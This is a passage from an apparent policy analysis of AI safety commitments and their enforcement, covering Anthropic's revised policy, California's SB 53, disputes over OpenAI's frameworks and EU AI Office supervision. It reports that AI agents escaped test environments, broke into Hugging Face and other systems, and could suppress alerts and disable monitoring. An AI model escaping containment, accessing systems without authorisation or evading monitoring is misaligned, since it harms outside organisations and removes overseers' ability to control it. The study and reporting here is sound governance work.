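The old rule may also have distorted the tests, because a company that tests its own models and must stop work if the result is bad has a strong reason to find a good result. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, as describing "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result, but the problem resembles the one in Gujarat, where auditors lied most about the pollutants most likely to bring a sanction.

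Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had. It now publishes a list of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on its models' risks. It also promises to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if the cost is similar. According to Anthropic's version history, it clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate. In the same update, it announced that it had met two of its goals. One was to launch a set of ambitious security research projects, which is easier than making a model hard to steal.

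Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research centre GovAI, came to see the change as an improvement on balance, because they prefer an honest account of what a company will do to a promise it will not keep. They had already doubted that Anthropic would keep its promise to pause, and since the second version of the policy, a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones.

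Williams and Freund also object that a pause would have been a convincing sign that a developer considered the danger serious, and that a report calling the risk unacceptable while defending a release won't have the same effect. They note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that its reports require outside review only in narrow circumstances. If Anthropic believes no company can act alone, they argue, it should campaign harder for regulation. Gallagher is more critical and predicts that other companies will follow if even the most safety-conscious developer minimises its commitments.

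The Future of Life Institute found in its index that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped promises to pause. OpenAI's framework, for example, lets it adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the index does not establish that one company's decision caused another's.

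The Seoul commitments allowed companies to revise their approach and explain why, and Anthropic gave its reasons at length. The new policy is harder to reconcile with the promise not to deploy a model whose risks exceed the company's thresholds. Since no government was responsible for interpreting that promise, Anthropic did not have to persuade anyone that it had kept its word.

### What a promise can do without a fine

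Despite these retreats, the policy seems to have changed some of Anthropic's practices. To meet its own standard, the company built increasingly accurate filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it has used them since May 2025. The evidence comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its policy worked, but the claim is specific, and outsiders can test the filters by trying to get past them.

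Voluntary commitments can also spread from one developer to others. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and Williams and Freund count eleven companies in all that followed Anthropic. Some have also introduced filters for biological weapons. These companies may have copied Anthropic, or they may have responded to the same risks and government pressure.

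A written promise gives employees and journalists something to hold a company to. A Google engineer who thinks a new model needs more testing can point to a sentence in Google's framework, and the Midas Project could challenge Google only because that sentence existed. Anthropic has an officer responsible for compliance and an anonymous channel for reporting violations. In 2024 it disclosed several lapses of its own, including a set of tests completed three days late. It responded to the missed deadline by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests would be worse.

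This kind of pressure depends on employees being able to speak. Of the nine companies in the index, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, and reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from disparaging it. The index is a form of publicity, like OSHA's press releases. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", and cited the five companies that had answered it. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five had also taken part in the previous edition, so participation had not grown since December.

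Regulators can sometimes treat a broken promise as deception, as the FTC did with Everalbum. But it is hard to prove that a company broke a vague promise, and a company that openly withdraws a promise before acting against it has probably deceived nobody. The threat of a deception case also gives developers a reason to promise less.

Finally, legislators can turn promises into law. California, New York and the EU have all drawn on the frameworks in writing their rules for frontier developers, and California's law binds companies to the frameworks they publish. Legislators can more easily require what several companies already do, because those companies can hardly call it impossible. But a company may write more cautiously once its words become binding. Anthropic met California's requirement with a separate document that Gallagher considers much thinner than its voluntary policy. The Future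 of Life Institute observed the opposite tendency across the industry, where five companies published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, possibly because of those deadlines.

### When keeping a promise is expensive

Suppose that breaking a public safety promise costs a developer $50 million in lost customers and staff. Publishing a promised safety framework costs $2 million, so the developer publishes it. Delaying a model for three months, as promised, costs $300 million if competitors keep releasing theirs, so the developer breaks that promise. It may also limit the damage to its reputation by first rewriting the promise and explaining why. If all its competitors delayed their models too, the cost of delay might fall to $40 million, and the developer would keep its promise. As in Kleiman's five-firm game, the same companies could end up all complying or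 all violating, but here no agency can threaten to punish the first violator.

Most of the record fits this account. Companies readily described their models' abilities, and four of the leading developers weakened the promise that could have hurt them most. Anthropic's security standard shows the same pressure on a smaller scale. In May 2025, the company narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders trying to steal a model. Anthropic called this a minor revision, and the earlier wording had already excluded the most dangerous insiders, those working for a foreign state. But the change came in the same month that Anthropic first applied its stricter safeguards and had to meet the standard.

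The missing Seoul frameworks fit less well, since they would have required little sacrifice. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted unrestricted use of its model, also fits less well. The company refused because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract. A company can therefore keep a voluntary limit despite a real loss, at least when its leaders believe in the limit and the demand to abandon it is explicit. Anthropic could also keep developing new models after losing one customer, which it could not have done during a pause.

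By July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. Each made this conditional on well-funded competitors in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on terms everyone could verify. None offered to pause first, and their proposals left open who would decide when to begin.

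## California's frontier AI law and the case against OpenAI

In September 2025, California became the first American state to make developers' safety promises legally binding. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) lets each large developer write its own safety framework and penalises it for breaking that framework. The law took effect in January 2026. By the end of the year, a watchdog group had repeatedly accused OpenAI of violating it. The state had also sued OpenAI, but under older laws.

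Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. The law firm Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that earlier proposals included outside audits and a "kill switch" for some systems, and that the final law has neither. According to a California Legislature analysis, late amendments weakened the bill further by cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removing contractors from the whistleblower protections, and keeping developers' risk assessments of internally used models confidential. Anthropic supported the bill and two industry groups opposed it, according to a California State Assembly analysis. OpenAI lobbied against the bill.

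### What developers must do

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. It places the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the safeguards for models that might be dangerous, the use of outside assessors, and the risk that a model inside the company will get around human oversight. The law sets no thresholds of its own and requires no particular safeguard. A developer may rewrite its framework at any time if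 it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

These duties concern only "catastrophic" risks, meaning foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The law does not cover a chatbot that encourages one user to harm himself.

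When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved in them. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models its own staff use. The developer writes these documents itself. SB 53 gives no official the power to inspect a developer or repeat its tests, so an agency that doubts a summary has to rely on investigative powers from other laws.

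Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how well they follow their frameworks. The law excuses a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no such exception for breaking a framework. A developer that misreads its own framework and releases a model too early has therefore violated the law, although the penalty depends on how serious the violation is.

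### Incidents, whistleblowers and penalties

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Four kinds of event count:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to model weights, and this results in death or injury;
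- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident. A company with poor monitoring discovers fewer incidents and has less to report, so a developer that worries mainly about legal trouble has a reason to monitor less closely. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary without company names, so competitors will learn what kinds of incident happen but not which companies had them.

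Employees are the law's main safeguard against a developer that conceals a violation. Staff responsible for handling the risk of critical incidents may report their company to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with authority over them if they reasonably believe that it has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger. The company may not punish them for doing so. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their response. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. An engineer outside the safety team has only the state's general whistleblower protections.

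Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty under SB 53, of up to $1 million per violation. An employee can sue over retaliation, but no employee, competitor or watchdog group can use the law to make a developer follow its own framework. General deterrence therefore depends on one elected official's priorities. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. New York's allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so repeat offenders face a greater threat, as they do under Harrington's watch list.

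### February: a coding model and an ambiguous sentence

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's main safety framework. The Midas Project soon alleged that OpenAI had broken this framework and therefore the law. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the group argued that a High rating required safeguards against misaligned behavior, such as a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

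OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber capability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently over long periods. It had already set out this reading in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model. In a note there, OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that any High model needed the safeguards before internal use. The company promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions of the framework.

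The choice between the two readings mattered because, if the framework required misalignment safeguards for every High model, OpenAI had come close to admitting that it lacked them. It had been monitoring its internal models for five months, but it checked their activity only after the fact. OpenAI acknowledges in its system card that this would not adequately prevent harm or stop a model from subverting other safeguards.

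Under OpenAI's narrower reading, the outcome depended on whether the model had long-range autonomy, which the company had no robust test for. It relied instead on proxies, such as a benchmark of computer-terminal tasks, and on its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. When a developer makes its duties depend on something it cannot measure, a violation is hard to prove because investigators cannot measure it either.

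Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Encode had co-sponsored SB 53 and so had an interest in seeing it enforced. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation embarrassing because the law asks so little. OpenAI could have changed its framework and explained why without breaking any rule.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known. Other developers learned that an outside group would compare their models with their frameworks, but not how the state would interpret an unclear sentence. They would have learned more from a public statement accepting or rejecting OpenAI's reading, even without a fine.

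### September: missing risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices met the requirements of SB 53 and the EU's code for general-purpose models. It covers four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. OpenAI said it would assign each new model a risk tier from one to three for each danger, with different safeguards at each tier.

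The Midas Project searched for these tiers and found none. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had assigned no tiers to the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, or GPT-6 Astra in September. On 14 September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year.

OpenAI said it was confident that it complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it described as the foundation of its approach to serious risks. Under that framework, it had given Astra the highest cyber rating, "Critical". OpenAI said the newer document explained how those practices matched legal requirements. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of loss of control, so one of the four promised assessments had no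 equivalent there.

This allegation is much easier to check than February's. Anyone can read a system card and see whether it assigns a tier, whereas the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex concerned an unclear sentence and an ability nobody could measure well. OpenAI's best defence is probably that it did the assessments but did not publish them in that form. A court would then have to decide whether the framework promised publication, and an investigator would need OpenAI's internal records to learn whether it had assigned any tiers.

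A missing tier could also be only a paperwork error. If OpenAI thoroughly studied the risk of losing control of Astra but forgot to write "tier 2" in the report, a penalty would improve its reports without changing its models. The violation would matter more if the company never assessed the risk. No official has publicly responded to the September allegation either.

### Why binding frameworks may become vague

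SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its framework but gives it no legal reward for writing a strict one. Suppose one developer promises not to release any model that scores above 20% on a particular test of weapons knowledge. Another promises "appropriate measures" if testing shows "elevated risk". Both release a model that scores 30%. An investigator can prove the first developer's violation with the test score alone. To prove a violation by the second, the state has to persuade a judge that the company's measures were not appropriate, while the company's experts testify that they were. The first developer therefore has a reason to adopt vaguer wording the next year.

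The dispute in February shows how the pressure works. OpenAI said it would rewrite the disputed sentence to require safeguards in fewer cases. The change may only correct a drafting mistake, as the company said, but an outside group relying on the new version would find fewer violations.

In May, however, three months after the dispute, OpenAI published a framework with numbered tiers for four dangers, one of which its older framework apparently did not cover. A company that cared only about avoiding liability would be unlikely to add a promise that can be checked. The EU's code may explain some of the detail, since the same document had to satisfy European officials. If so, a state that requires little can benefit from a stricter regulator elsewhere.

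The law also limits how vague a framework can be. A framework must describe how the developer defines its thresholds, and publishing one that does not can bring a penalty. A developer that uses vague words to appear more careful than it is may be making a misleading statement. Developers must also publicly justify material changes, so competitors, journalists and their own staff can see when a developer replaces a number with a vague description. A developer can still be vague from the beginning, because the law requires it only to describe its approach.

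There are also good reasons to leave some details open. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi (2026) co-wrote, lists the right level of detail in frameworks among the main choices California still has to make. It argues that companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, should design their own practices and that the government should check their claims. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. If a law had set a passing score on the quick biology tests that Anthropic's models outgrew, for example, it would have needed rewriting within a year or two.

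That argument supports flexible thresholds more than unclear ones. SB 53 already allows a developer to promise to stop at a specific score, replace the test when it becomes useless, and publish the reason. California could reduce the incentive to be vague by requiring every framework to name its tests, the results that would trigger each safeguard, and the person who decides. Without such a requirement, raising the penalty could make frameworks vaguer, because a developer that risks $50 million for breaking a precise promise has more reason to avoid making one than a developer that risks $1 million.

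### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents in an environment that should have been isolated when they escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, and Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes within days.

This was an autonomous cyberattack by models outside their developer's control, the kind of event legislators had in mind when they wrote SB 53. Yet Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state did not think the attack met the reporting threshold. Under the law, loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. The damage was apparently also far below $1 billion.

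The fourth category, deception that subverts a developer's controls, might have fitted better because it does not require an injury. The law exempts tests designed to provoke such deception, but OpenAI's agents were taking a test of their hacking ability. Still, the state would have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI to evade its controls, and that this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The public record in July probably did not contain enough evidence to show that. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, has said that adopting the narrower law was a mistake.

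An incident that falls outside the reporting rule can still be evidence of a violation. SB 53 requires large developers to manage the risks of internal use and to follow their frameworks, whether or not anyone is hurt. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) revived the February dispute on these grounds. Different models were involved, so the break-in did not prove that the Midas Project had read the sentence correctly, but it made the missing safeguards look much less like a technicality.

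### From a letter to a lawsuit

A group of state attorneys general responded within two weeks, writing to OpenAI on 4 August (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They objected that the company had run the test without the filters that normally stop its models from attempting dangerous cyber activity, and had not confirmed that the test environment was secure.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) reports that he served a subpoena on OpenAI around 30 September and that his office was monitoring whether the rest of the industry obeyed California law. KQED notes that OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company was tied to an earlier agreement with him.

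California Attorney General Bonta sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and on public nuisance law, which lets officials act against conduct that endangers the community. Neither law requires a minimum number of injuries, and SB 53 expressly preserves remedies under other laws. The unfair competition law also lets the state base claims on violations of other statutes, so the state could still cite violations of SB 53 in the case.

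The state's complaint, on which no court has ruled, alleges that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state attributes this account of the discovery to OpenAI itself. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had left the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources.

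According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That count does not measure severity, and some of the incidents may have been brief and harmless, but the state lists attacks on code databases, public information websites, a foreign government's health data and OpenAI's own systems. The state also accuses OpenAI of answering the subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages, and of refusing to describe all the incidents it knew about.

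If the allegation about Hugging Face is true, the victim detected the attack before the developer did. Enforcement that depends on victims noticing attacks is unlikely to be a strong deterrent. Hugging Face had security staff who could recognise an intrusion, but a small business might never have noticed an agent quietly copying its data. Because developers cannot report attacks they do not know about, solving this problem could require a rule that they monitor their agents during tests, rather than incident reports alone.

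Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by promising strict controls and constant oversight while it broke its own policies. This claim resembles the FTC's case against Everalbum and may be the easiest to prove, because the state can compare OpenAI's published statements with the company's records. The nuisance claim is less familiar, and a judge would have to decide whether testing an AI model without adequate controls endangers the public in the same sense as conduct that courts have treated as a nuisance.

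In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from its instructions or goals. He added that the company took misalignment seriously and would keep working with Bonta's office.

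OpenAI's objection that it was singled out describes exemplary enforcement fairly well, since Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed escapes but Bonta's case names only OpenAI. Suing only OpenAI may be reasonable if its incidents were worse or more numerous. But if Pusateri is right that every major laboratory faces the same problem, the others have more reason to fear a similar lawsuit, and the case could deter them.

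A win for California could cost OpenAI far more than SB 53's $1 million penalty. Besides civil penalties, Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct he considers unlawful. An order about testing would directly change how OpenAI tests, and other developers could treat its requirements as a guide to what California expects. Until then, they have to guess which precautions would satisfy a judge, because the unfair competition and nuisance laws contain no rules for testing AI agents.

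### What changed before California sued

OpenAI's known safety changes began well before the lawsuit, so their timing limits what enforcement could have caused.

| Date in 2026 | What officials did | What OpenAI and other developers did |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | No formal action yet known | OpenAI discloses the break-in; Anthropic and Meta disclose similar escapes |
| August | Several states write to OpenAI on 4 August | OpenAI pauses some work on Astra, starts rewriting its safety rules, and asks for a stronger SB 53 on 21 August |
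| September | California's investigation is under way; Bonta serves a subpoena around 30 September | OpenAI describes its safeguards for Astra on 1 September and releases the model two days later |
| October | The investigation continues | OpenAI reports that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring |
| November | Bonta sues on 16 November | OpenAI publishes research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise |

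*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some internal work involving Astra until it could introduce stronger security controls. This pause was the clearest change in practice. The company said that its new safeguards needed substantial engineering work and computing power, and had delayed its research at great cost. These are the company's own statements, but the work and delay they describe suggest that it changed more than its paperwork.

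The pause came three months before the lawsuit, so the lawsuit could have caused it only to the extent that OpenAI expected to be sued. The letter of 4 August might have contributed. OpenAI also had strong reasons of its own to pause, because its agents had just embarrassed it publicly and, according to California, had attacked its internal systems. Astra had also reached the Critical cyber threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. If that framework is binding under SB 53, OpenAI had a legal duty to apply whatever safeguards it required at that level. The law could therefore have influenced the decision to pause without any official taking action, though no public evidence shows that it did.

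OpenAI's request for a stronger law is also hard to attribute to enforcement. In the post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company asked California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, describes OpenAI as the first major laboratory to call for changes to SB 53. The proposed monitoring would cover conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That includes the attack on Hugging Face but probably not an agent that disabled only OpenAI's own monitoring, a danger OpenAI addressed in a separate request for stronger cybersecurity rules throughout development.

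The company may have wanted to prevent another accident, improve its reputation before officials decided what to do, or make its competitors bear the same costs. Darren Kimura, whose company sells systems for controlling AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that expensive requirements could protect established developers from smaller ones but might still be necessary. A year earlier, OpenAI had warned Newsom that small companies often could not afford compliance costs that large ones could absorb.

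SB 53 more plausibly prompted the framework of May 2026, because OpenAI said it published the document to address SB 53 and the EU's code. But the Midas Project's second allegation is that OpenAI did not follow the framework. If OpenAI disclosed its 80 losses of control in response to California's investigation, the subpoena may have informed the state of many incidents that SB 53's reporting rule had not brought to light. An EU inquiry into the same incidents could add to that information.

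The lawsuit's effect on other developers is still unknown. Anthropic and Meta disclosed their escapes long before California sued anyone, perhaps because news from OpenAI led them to check their own systems, much as news of a fine reminded other firms to check their pollution controls. As of early December, less than three weeks after California sued, no competitor had publicly attributed a change in its testing to the lawsuit. A change next year will be hard to interpret, because these companies' concerns about their own agents could also be the reason for it.

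The lawsuit could also make developers less open. OpenAI had no known duty in California to disclose the July incident, and the complaint repeatedly uses material that the company published or volunteered. According to Boone, this includes the October report about agents that could disable monitoring. A lawyer at another laboratory could reasonably advise it to publish less. Withholding information would have helped OpenAI little in July, because Hugging Face already knew about the attack, but it would help a developer whose incident no outsider had noticed. A legal duty to report every loss of control, even when nobody was hurt, would prevent developers from choosing to withhold such incidents.

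## The European Union's supervision of general-purpose AI models

European officials can now inspect AI developers, a power that SB 53 does not give to anyone in California. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces these rules. Its powers make the EU the closest thing to a routine supervisor of frontier developers, but the office has held them only since 2 August 2026.

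The Act requires every "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning a company that offers one, to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also deal with "systemic risks", or risks of large-scale harm. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, these include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, as in California, but also harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

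### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office has four main powers, which the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) lists by article of the Act.

| Article | Power | Publicly known use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | Requests from 24 August |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and require access to it | None |
| 93 | Require corrective measures, or restrict or withdraw a model | None |
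| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

An inquiry normally starts with a request for information. If a provider does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and fine the provider for ignoring that one, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can punish a refusal in itself, without proving that the model was unsafe.

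The power to request information helps officials detect violations that outsiders cannot see. If officials ask a developer for the results of a test it skipped, the developer has to admit the omission, refuse to answer or invent a result. The AI Act allows fines for both refusals and false answers.

If the documents leave doubt, the office can test the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. It can then require the provider to add safeguards or, in serious cases, to stop offering the model in the EU. A withdrawal order would resemble Italy's 2023 restriction of ChatGPT, which led OpenAI to make changes within a month.

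The maximum fine is far above the $1 million that California can impose for each violation of SB 53. For a developer with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum of 3% of turnover is €1.2 billion. If skipping a test is worth €10 million to that developer, the maximum fine deters skipping it if the chance of a fine exceeds 0.83%. If the Commission would impose only a tenth of the maximum, the chance has to exceed 8.3%. The alternative maximum of €15 million applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, and it could be ruinous for a small one.

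Developers also have less opportunity to choose their regulator than under European privacy law. A court annulled OpenAI's Italian privacy fine because the case should have moved to Ireland. But only the AI Office supervises general-purpose models in the EU, so a developer could not move a case to another regulator by opening a subsidiary in another member state.

### The code of practice

The Act describes providers' duties in broad terms, so independent experts wrote a code of practice that explains how to meet them. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it in 2025. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

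A company that refuses to sign the code still has to obey the Act. The AI Office expects providers to have signed the code or to satisfy its three chapters in another way, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. Google can therefore point to its compliance with the code, while Meta has to persuade officials that its own methods are good enough.

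Signatories with the most advanced models promise to write a safety framework and to send the AI Office a report on each such model when they release it. These reports are the closest European equivalent to the American paper mills' monthly figures, but officials have no simple limit to compare them with. The code also gives signatories less incentive to be vague than SB 53 does, because it sets a minimum that they cannot lower on their own, though they still choose the level of risk they consider unacceptable.

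Commitment 8 of the code shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company does what its documents say. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses this commitment, which requires a company to assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. The company must describe these roles in its framework and give the people who hold them enough staff, money, information and computing power.

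Anyone with the framework can check whether it describes the four roles, but officials would need internal records to learn whether the person responsible for a risk can get computing time for a safety test that competes with a product launch. The Commission published this analysis, with a checklist for providers, in October 2026, more than a year after companies began signing. Until then, a company could more easily defend a weak arrangement as a reasonable reading of the text.

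### A year of duties without penalties

Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. The delay gave companies time to adapt and offers a rough test of how they treat a legal duty that carries no penalty.

Before the year began, the Commission planned to rely on independent scientists to monitor the models and send the AI Office "qualified alerts" about dangerous capabilities or systemic risks (Bertuzzi, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, 2025). But it did not announce the panel's 60 members until 1 June 2026, when ten of the twelve months had passed (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

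Mätzler describes supervision during the year as "very cooperative". The AI Office could ask for information, but companies could decide how much to give. In June 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that complying with requests for information and access to models would become mandatory in August, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model, but under a voluntary arrangement a developer can choose which agency sees which model.

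Compliance was poor even with requirements that anyone could check. Euractiv reports that many developers published only sketchy summaries of their training data, and some published none. Some also ignored informal questions about copyright. Fear of copyright lawsuits may explain their reluctance better than the lack of a penalty does, because authors and publishers can learn from a detailed summary whom to sue.

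Several developers published fuller safety frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. They may have been preparing for August, when European officials could begin to punish them, but California's law could equally have caused the improvement.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office's first formal requests were dated 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, and Virkkunen confirmed them to Euractiv two days later. The office asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules, and it asked some providers of the most advanced models about safety as well. Virkkunen did not name any of the companies.

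The copyright requests resembled warning letters. They went to developers that had not published the required summary or had not answered informal questions, so recipients knew that the office had noticed a specific failing.

Virkkunen said in a speech in Dublin that the safety questions covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used" (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On security, the office asked how developers prevented people or AI from stealing a model and whether models ran in environments they could not escape. It also asked how much access outside evaluators had, what developers did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored a model after release.

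A developer can answer such questions honestly and still be wrong. Before July 2026, OpenAI would presumably have told the office that its test environment was isolated, because it believed that it was. Officials could have found the error only by examining the environment or asking for records of how the company had tested it. The requests may still have been useful, since an engineer who has to describe a safeguard in writing may notice that it is missing.

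Virkkunen said the Commission did not send the safety requests to every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them. If companies that talk to the office get fewer formal demands, they have a reason to cooperate, much as firms in Harrington's model have a reason to stay off the watch list. But dialogue can also let a friendly company avoid giving written answers that might later prove false.

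Most of these questions could come from a routine supervisor, since they apply to any frontier developer, whether or not it has had an accident. But the timing fits a response to a scandal, because the office sent them three weeks after it gained its powers and about five weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. No schedule for repeating the questions is publicly known, and they would count as routine supervision only if the office asked them again in a year without a major incident.

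### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office's most serious inquiry concerns agents that reached other organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model accessed three outside organisations' systems without authorisation. In October, Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported that the Commission was demanding answers from both companies. Two days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission's action as an investigation.

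Both developers had already given the office documents voluntarily. The office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to the Euronews report that Constantin summarises. Officials who could only make informal requests would have had to accept the voluntary documents, though these may have been the best the companies could produce at short notice.

Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission later also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. The question about changed practices is the most useful for judging deterrence, because the answers could show what the companies did after the incidents and perhaps why.

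Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December and, citing Bloomberg, that it might open formal investigations as early as that month. The Commission had sent its first requests about five weeks before California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, but California had already sued by the time the Commission was considering formal proceedings.

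On 16 September, three weeks after the first requests, OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster. This could be an early effect of European supervision, but any of three other events could also have prompted it. American states had written to the company in August, outside researchers had exposed another incident five days before the announcement, and the heads of leading developers had agreed over the previous weekend to strengthen their safety work.

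### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

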